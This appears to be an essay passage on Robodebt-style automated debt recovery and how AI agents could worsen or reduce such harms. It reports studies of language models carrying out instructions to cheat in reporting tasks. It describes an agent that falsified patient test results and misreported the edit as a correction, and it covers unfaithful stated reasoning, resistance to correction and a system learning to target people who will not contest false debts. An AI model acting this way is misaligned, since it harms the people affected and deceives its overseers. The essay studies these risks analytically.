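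Robodebt's software applied a rule that people had chosen, and it was the department that pursued the savings, so the claim that systems pursue objectives is not literally true of Robodebt. An AI agent with a savings target and access to the records can look for a method by itself, so it could average people's incomes without being told to. But a language model's developer also trains it to follow certain rules and refuse certain requests, so the target is not the only influence on what it does. Researchers can measure how often a model breaks those rules to meet its target.

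The claim that official objectives omit respect fits Robodebt's budget and the Dutch break-even requirement. It fits Amsterdam less well, since the city counted needless investigations and tried to distribute them equally. With language models, agencies can no longer excuse the omission by saying that respect has to be turned into a number, because they can tell a model in plain words to consider every reply and demand nothing without evidence. Managers would probably still judge the results in dollars, though, so the model would have a financial target as well as these written instructions.

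More capable AI can reduce these harms as well as increase them. In the earlier example of 1,000 flagged people, 700 of whom owed nothing, a check cost A$100 and an automatic demand A$10. Suppose a language model can check a case as reliably as an official for A$10. Checking everyone would then gain A$290,000, the same as sending automatic demands and refunding every wrong payment. If refunds cost anything to process, checking would gain more, and an agency that skipped checks only to save staff time would no longer have a reason to.

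An agency that keeps wrongful payments would still gain A$640,000 by sending demands automatically. Cheap checks do not reduce this incentive, because the extra money comes from people who owe nothing. More capable AI therefore helps when treating people properly was too expensive, but not when the agency profits from wrongful payments, and Robodebt had both problems.

### What a capable model could have done

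Robodebt was crude, and this is a serious objection to drawing lessons from it. A current language model, given the Social Security Act and asked whether an annual total proves what someone earned in a particular fortnight, would very probably answer correctly. Such a model could have read the cleaner's letter about the job that ended, requested payroll records from the employer, and found, before anyone sent a notice, that the A$7,020 debt did not exist. It could have explained the result in the cleaner's first language at any hour. It could have read every tribunal decision, which the appeals branch said its staff could not do, and identified that several of them rejected debts for the same reason.

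This would have met most of the complaints in the definition of dignitary harm. A person who gets a hearing, usable reasons and a correct answer has little left to object to, except perhaps that no human was involved. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* gives some evidence on that objection. In its experiment, participants dealt with a model in place of another person and reacted badly to it in some respects. But they behaved about as well towards the model when the other person had chosen to delegate as when it had taken over at random, and they generally considered open delegation appropriate.

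Colleen Taylor, the lawyers at Social Services and Terry Carney all understood the fault in Robodebt, which counts against the objection's premise that the main problem was a lack of understanding. A capable model might have been just one more participant who understood it, when the recipients needed somebody who would also decline to send the letters.

### Whether machines refuse

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on people handing over a task that rewards cheating. In the basic task, participants watched ten die rolls and reported the results, earning from one cent for a reported 1 to six cents for a reported 6. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others left the reporting to simple software, which they instructed by writing a rule for each roll, choosing example data for the software to learn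 from, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | about 95% |
| Through rules they wrote | about 75% |
| Through example data they chose | about 50% |
| Through a goal they set on the dial | about 15% |

The results were almost the same in a study of 597 people who had to use an assigned method and another of 801 people who could choose whether to delegate. The measure is strict for the dial, since only one of its seven settings counted as honest. Even so, people who would not write "if the roll is 1, report 6" were quite willing to ask for more profit.

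Robodebt belongs in the second row of the table. Officials had to specify income averaging, and the royal commission could later find out who had known about it. A minister who gives an AI agent a savings goal may never have to approve its method or even hear about it.

The researchers then had 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language for a human and for a machine. They found no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. But in the dice task and a second task about evading a tax that went to the Red Cross, humans carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they were paid to follow instructions. Four language models carried out about 95% of such instructions in the dice task and 60% in the tax task.

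Warnings reduced the models' dishonesty, but how much depended on the wording. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity had little effect on most of the models. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. These models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The stakes were also tiny, but a participant's refusal to cheat for a few cents is some evidence that human reluctance can be a safeguard, and that an agency may lose it by automating.

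*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on newer models. It first appeared in December 2025 and now covers models from spring 2026. The benchmark has 40 tasks in which an agent working honestly would miss a performance target. The agent's instructions included the target and the job's ethical or legal rules, and its simulated computer had loopholes it could exploit. One version of each task ordered the agent to reach the target, while the other only made clear that reaching it would be good.

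In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial. Of the 55 patients on file, 30 qualified and 25 had a test result slightly above the limit. An agent running on MiniMax M2.7 wrote that the 25 results might be "data entry errors", replaced them with invented ones and reported that it had corrected the data. There was no sign of any error. An agent with a debt target and permission to edit earnings records could falsify the cleaner's earnings in much the same way.

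Li and colleagues tested 12 models and used four of them as judges. The judges found deliberate violations in 298 of 950 valid runs, or 31%. The rate was 0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (80 runs), 21% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 44% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63% for xAI's Grok 4.20. Agents sometimes broke the rules without orders. In 30 pairs of runs, the agent did so only in the version that described the target as desirable, compared with 50 pairs in which it did so only under orders.

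The researchers then showed each model its own violations and asked it to judge them. The models rated 247 of the 298 (83%) as unethical. This is the best available evidence that models do not reliably refuse to do what they can recognise as wrong. It is slightly weaker than it looks, because a model that condemns an action when asked may not have considered whether it was ethical while working on the task.

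The evidence on whether more capable models break more rules is mixed. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that the violation rate had fallen in five cases and risen in four. Only two of the changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases, from 6% to 21% for GPT and from 40% to 63% for Grok. Within model families, the larger model did worse in one case and better in another. These results don't show that violations generally increase with capability, and Claude Opus 4.7 shows that a capable agent can leave a target unmet. But agencies can't rely on buying a newer model to prevent violations.

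The tasks were artificial, none involved a benefits agency, and no human checked the judges' scores. Because Li and colleagues built the tasks to elicit misbehavior, the rates do not predict how often an agency's system would misbehave. Small changes in setting also had large effects. Agents manipulated data in 67% of runs when preparing a journal article, but in fewer than 5% when preparing a grant application with nearly identical steps. An agency would therefore have to test a model on the agency's own work, with the agency's own targets.

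### Fewer people who can object

Robodebt needed compliance officers, call-centre workers, lawyers and debt collectors. Most of them went along with it, but a few complained, and their emails and statements to journalists later became evidence.

Suppose 400 officers each have a 1% chance of reporting an unlawful practice, independently of one another. The chance that at least one reports it is 98%. The real figure would be lower, because staff who fear the same managers tend to stay silent together. But if an agency replaces the officers with copies of one model and gives every copy the same instructions, their responses will be much more alike than those of any group of people, so either nearly all of them will object or nearly none will.

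If nearly all of them object, this is a better safeguard than Robodebt had. Taylor could not stop a letter that someone else was handling, but a model that declined to average incomes would decline in every case at once. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its general-purpose models, relies on a similar idea. It says that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed many people's cooperation, and that Claude should refuse to cooperate, as some of those people would. This passage would not have covered Robodebt, which was a savings measure approved by Cabinet, but the reasoning about staff also applies there.

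Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to machines may also leave more evidence than delegating to people. An agency that keeps every instruction it gives a model could more easily trace who asked for what. It would have to store those records where the managers concerned could not edit them.

### Convincing reasons

Centrelink's print-outs, with their unexplained acronyms, at least looked as if nobody had tried to justify the debt. A language model can send the cleaner a clear, courteous letter explaining the same false debt. The letter may also misstate how the system reached the result, and the cleaner is less likely to appeal if the explanation sounds right.

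In the case of the invented "data entry errors", an agent produced a reason to fit what it was about to do. In a more systematic test in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions along with hints at the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and that of DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old now, but an agency would need a good reason to assume that its own model does better.

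Officials also give reasons that did not determine their decisions, as Aziz Huq stressed in defending machine decisions. A model is easier to examine in one respect. If the letter says the debt depends on the date the cleaner's job ended, an auditor can change the date, run the case again and see whether the debt changes. The auditor can repeat this for thousands of cases, which is impossible with an official, who would remember the previous answer. But a claimant who receives one polished letter cannot run these tests, so someone else has to.

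### Decisions that no common rule exposes

Robodebt treated hundreds of thousands of people the same way. This made it cruel on a large scale, but it also meant that one argument could defeat it and that people could recognise their own case in somebody else's. If a system handles each person differently, people may have no similar cases to compare with their own.

In the earlier example, 700 people owe nothing. If half of them would pay a false demand and the other half would contest it, a capable system might learn to tell the two groups apart from their records and past letters. If it wrote only to the 300 people who owe money and the 350 innocent people who would pay, the agency's gain would rise from A$640,000 to A$643,500, because it would send 350 fewer letters. The extra money is trivial, but the number of people wrongly accused would fall by half and complaints would disappear. The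 scheme would have improved on most of the measures a manager might look at, although it would now pick out the people least able to defend themselves.

A system that learns from experience which cases end in payment and which end in trouble could start doing this without anyone intending it. An agency could find out only by rechecking a random sample of the debts that people had paid without complaint, and it has little reason to do so unless someone requires it to.

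Tailoring can help or harm applicants, depending on whether the system adjusts to what they need or to what they will put up with. Beck and Ranchordás wanted administrative law to be slightly different for everyone, and a tool that detected the daughter's exhaustion in the aged care example would be tailoring its decision to the applicant.

### Ways to constrain a system

An agency that orders a model to average incomes could meet with one of several constraints.

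| Constraint | What happens to the order | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prohibition | The system rejects it if someone has already banned debts without evidence | Nobody has yet written a ban on the next bad method |
| Open refusal | The system declines and tells the agency so | The system may misjudge the case, or the agency may buy another |
| Deferral to an official | The system raises the problem and follows the official's answer | The official may want the savings |
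| Stopping when evidence is missing | The system raises no debt until it has evidence for each fortnight | Somebody has to define sufficient evidence, and some real debts go uncollected |

AI developers' own prohibitions would not have covered averaging. Anthropic's hard constraints include a ban on helping with biological weapons (Azar 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). Microsoft published a 37-page draft code for its own models in September 2026 (Revell 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Its red lines, which customers cannot override, are cyberattacks, mass harm and deception (Gibson 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). These choices are sensible for a company that has to write a few rules for every customer. A ban on demanding money without evidence would have to come from the agency or the legislature, and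 the dice experiments suggest that it should name the forbidden act instead of appealing to fairness.

Anthropic also limits what a business customer can make Claude do to users. The customer may restrict Claude to certain topics, but may not have it demean users, deceive them against their interests or help with clearly illegal acts against them. Claude should also tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere. These rules would give the cleaner some protection when typing questions into an agency's website. But if the model works through files in the background, its user is the official, and the cleaner is only someone the files are about. Anthropic asks Claude to keep caring about such people's interests, but does not give them the same list of protections. Nearly everyone Robodebt harmed would have been in this weaker position. The constitution also does not fully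 fit some models Anthropic builds for specialised uses, so an agency's version might follow different rules.

Open refusal requires more judgement from the model. Anthropic compares it to conscientious objection. Claude may decline a task, and need not always explain why, but it should not hand over deliberately poor work while pretending to do its best. In a benefits office, an agent that quietly botched debt assessments in protest would put errors in the files of the people it was trying to protect. Microsoft's approach is to count any violation of its code of conduct as a failure, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Under that rule, an agent that met its target by inventing test results would have failed the task. Many of the agents in the benchmark apparently did not work to this standard.

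Both companies also want their models to defer to people. Microsoft's draft forbids its models to expand their own goals or to resist correction or shutdown by authorised people, and it applies the same rules to any other AI systems they delegate work to. Anthropic for now ranks safety, mainly meaning not undermining appropriate human oversight, above ethics, because training may have given a model bad values that nobody has noticed. Such deference may be hard to achieve. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution*, a critique, describes the older theoretical view that a rational agent would resist changes to its preferences because, once changed, it would no longer pursue what it wants now.

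A system that deferred perfectly to officials, including by accepting shutdown, would have done little for Robodebt's victims. Officials could have switched off the software on any day between 2015 and 2019, but those with the power to do so wanted the scheme or did not want to know what was wrong with it. Accepting shutdown protects the public only from harms that a system's owners want to stop. A benefits agency therefore needs a model that accepts being switched off but does not carry out every order it receives while it is running. Deferral also works better if the model refers problems to someone who is not responsible for delivering the savings.

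Stopping when evidence is missing seems the best of the four for debts. It does not depend on the model having good values or on an official having courage, and an auditor can test it by submitting files with gaps and counting how many produce a demand. But stopping has to mean holding back the action against the person, not the person's income. Software that suspends a benefit whenever a document is missing would also be stopping for lack of evidence, and it would leave the cleaner unable to pay the rent.

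These constraints work only if the model follows them, and a published code is mainly evidence of what its developer intends. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against their developers' published rules, mainly using the developers' own models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. No one can yet test Microsoft's draft this way, because the company plans to revise it after public consultation and use it to guide models from 2027.

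### Who decides when government and model disagree

Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* argues that the rules for chatbots have been too dull to attract attention, and that this will change once AI is a large part of the economy and the military. The essay raises the question of what a model's chain of command should be at that point. A benefits office may be one of the first places where that question comes up.

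If Human Services had run Robodebt with a language model in early 2017 and the model had objected to averaging, managers could have shown it the new opinion from Social Services and withheld the contradictory advice from 2014. Officials were not frank with Cabinet or the Ombudsman, so they probably would not have been frank with the model.

If the department persuades the model to proceed, it has only won over one more adviser. If the model still refuses, against the view of the government's own lawyers, then a private company, probably a foreign one, has in effect decided how Australia collects its debts. Nobody elected that company, and its next model might just as easily refuse to collect lawful debts. Claimants could also suffer if a model wrongly refused to process their applications.

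The dilemma is less severe if refusing to help does not amount to a veto. A government whose model declines can still change the law, ask a court, or assign the work to staff if it can find people willing to do it. Anthropic takes roughly this position. Claude can object and decline, but should not sabotage the work, and for now should not report its customers to outsiders without authorisation, because its judgement about such things isn't yet good enough. That limit is reasonable for a system that can be wrong in thousands of conversations at once. But it also means that a refusal may go no further than Taylor's emails did, unless the law requires agencies to report it. Parliament could require them to record refusals and send them to an ombudsman, and require a named official to sign any decision to go ahead regardless.

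Agencies could also avoid refusals by choosing a supplier whose system is less likely to refuse. When Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent by its past die-roll reports, participants preferred dishonest agents, and chose fully dishonest machines more readily than fully dishonest humans. An agency that compares suppliers by how much money their systems recovered in a trial could likewise choose a dishonest system without examining its methods. A public rule that applies to every supplier is therefore more useful than one company's ethical standards.

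The Dutch case is harder, because until October 2019 the highest administrative court held that the law required full repayment. A model that refused to demand €8,000 over a shortfall of €200 would have been putting its developer's ethics above the court's reading of the statute. The court later abandoned that reading, but few people would want software to have a general power to overrule judges because they might change their minds. The model could still have calculated both the full repayment and the proportionate one for every family, €8,000 and €160 in this example, and recorded them together in the file. A yearly list of the differences could have gone to parliament without overruling the court, and it would have been much harder to lose than Palmen's memo.
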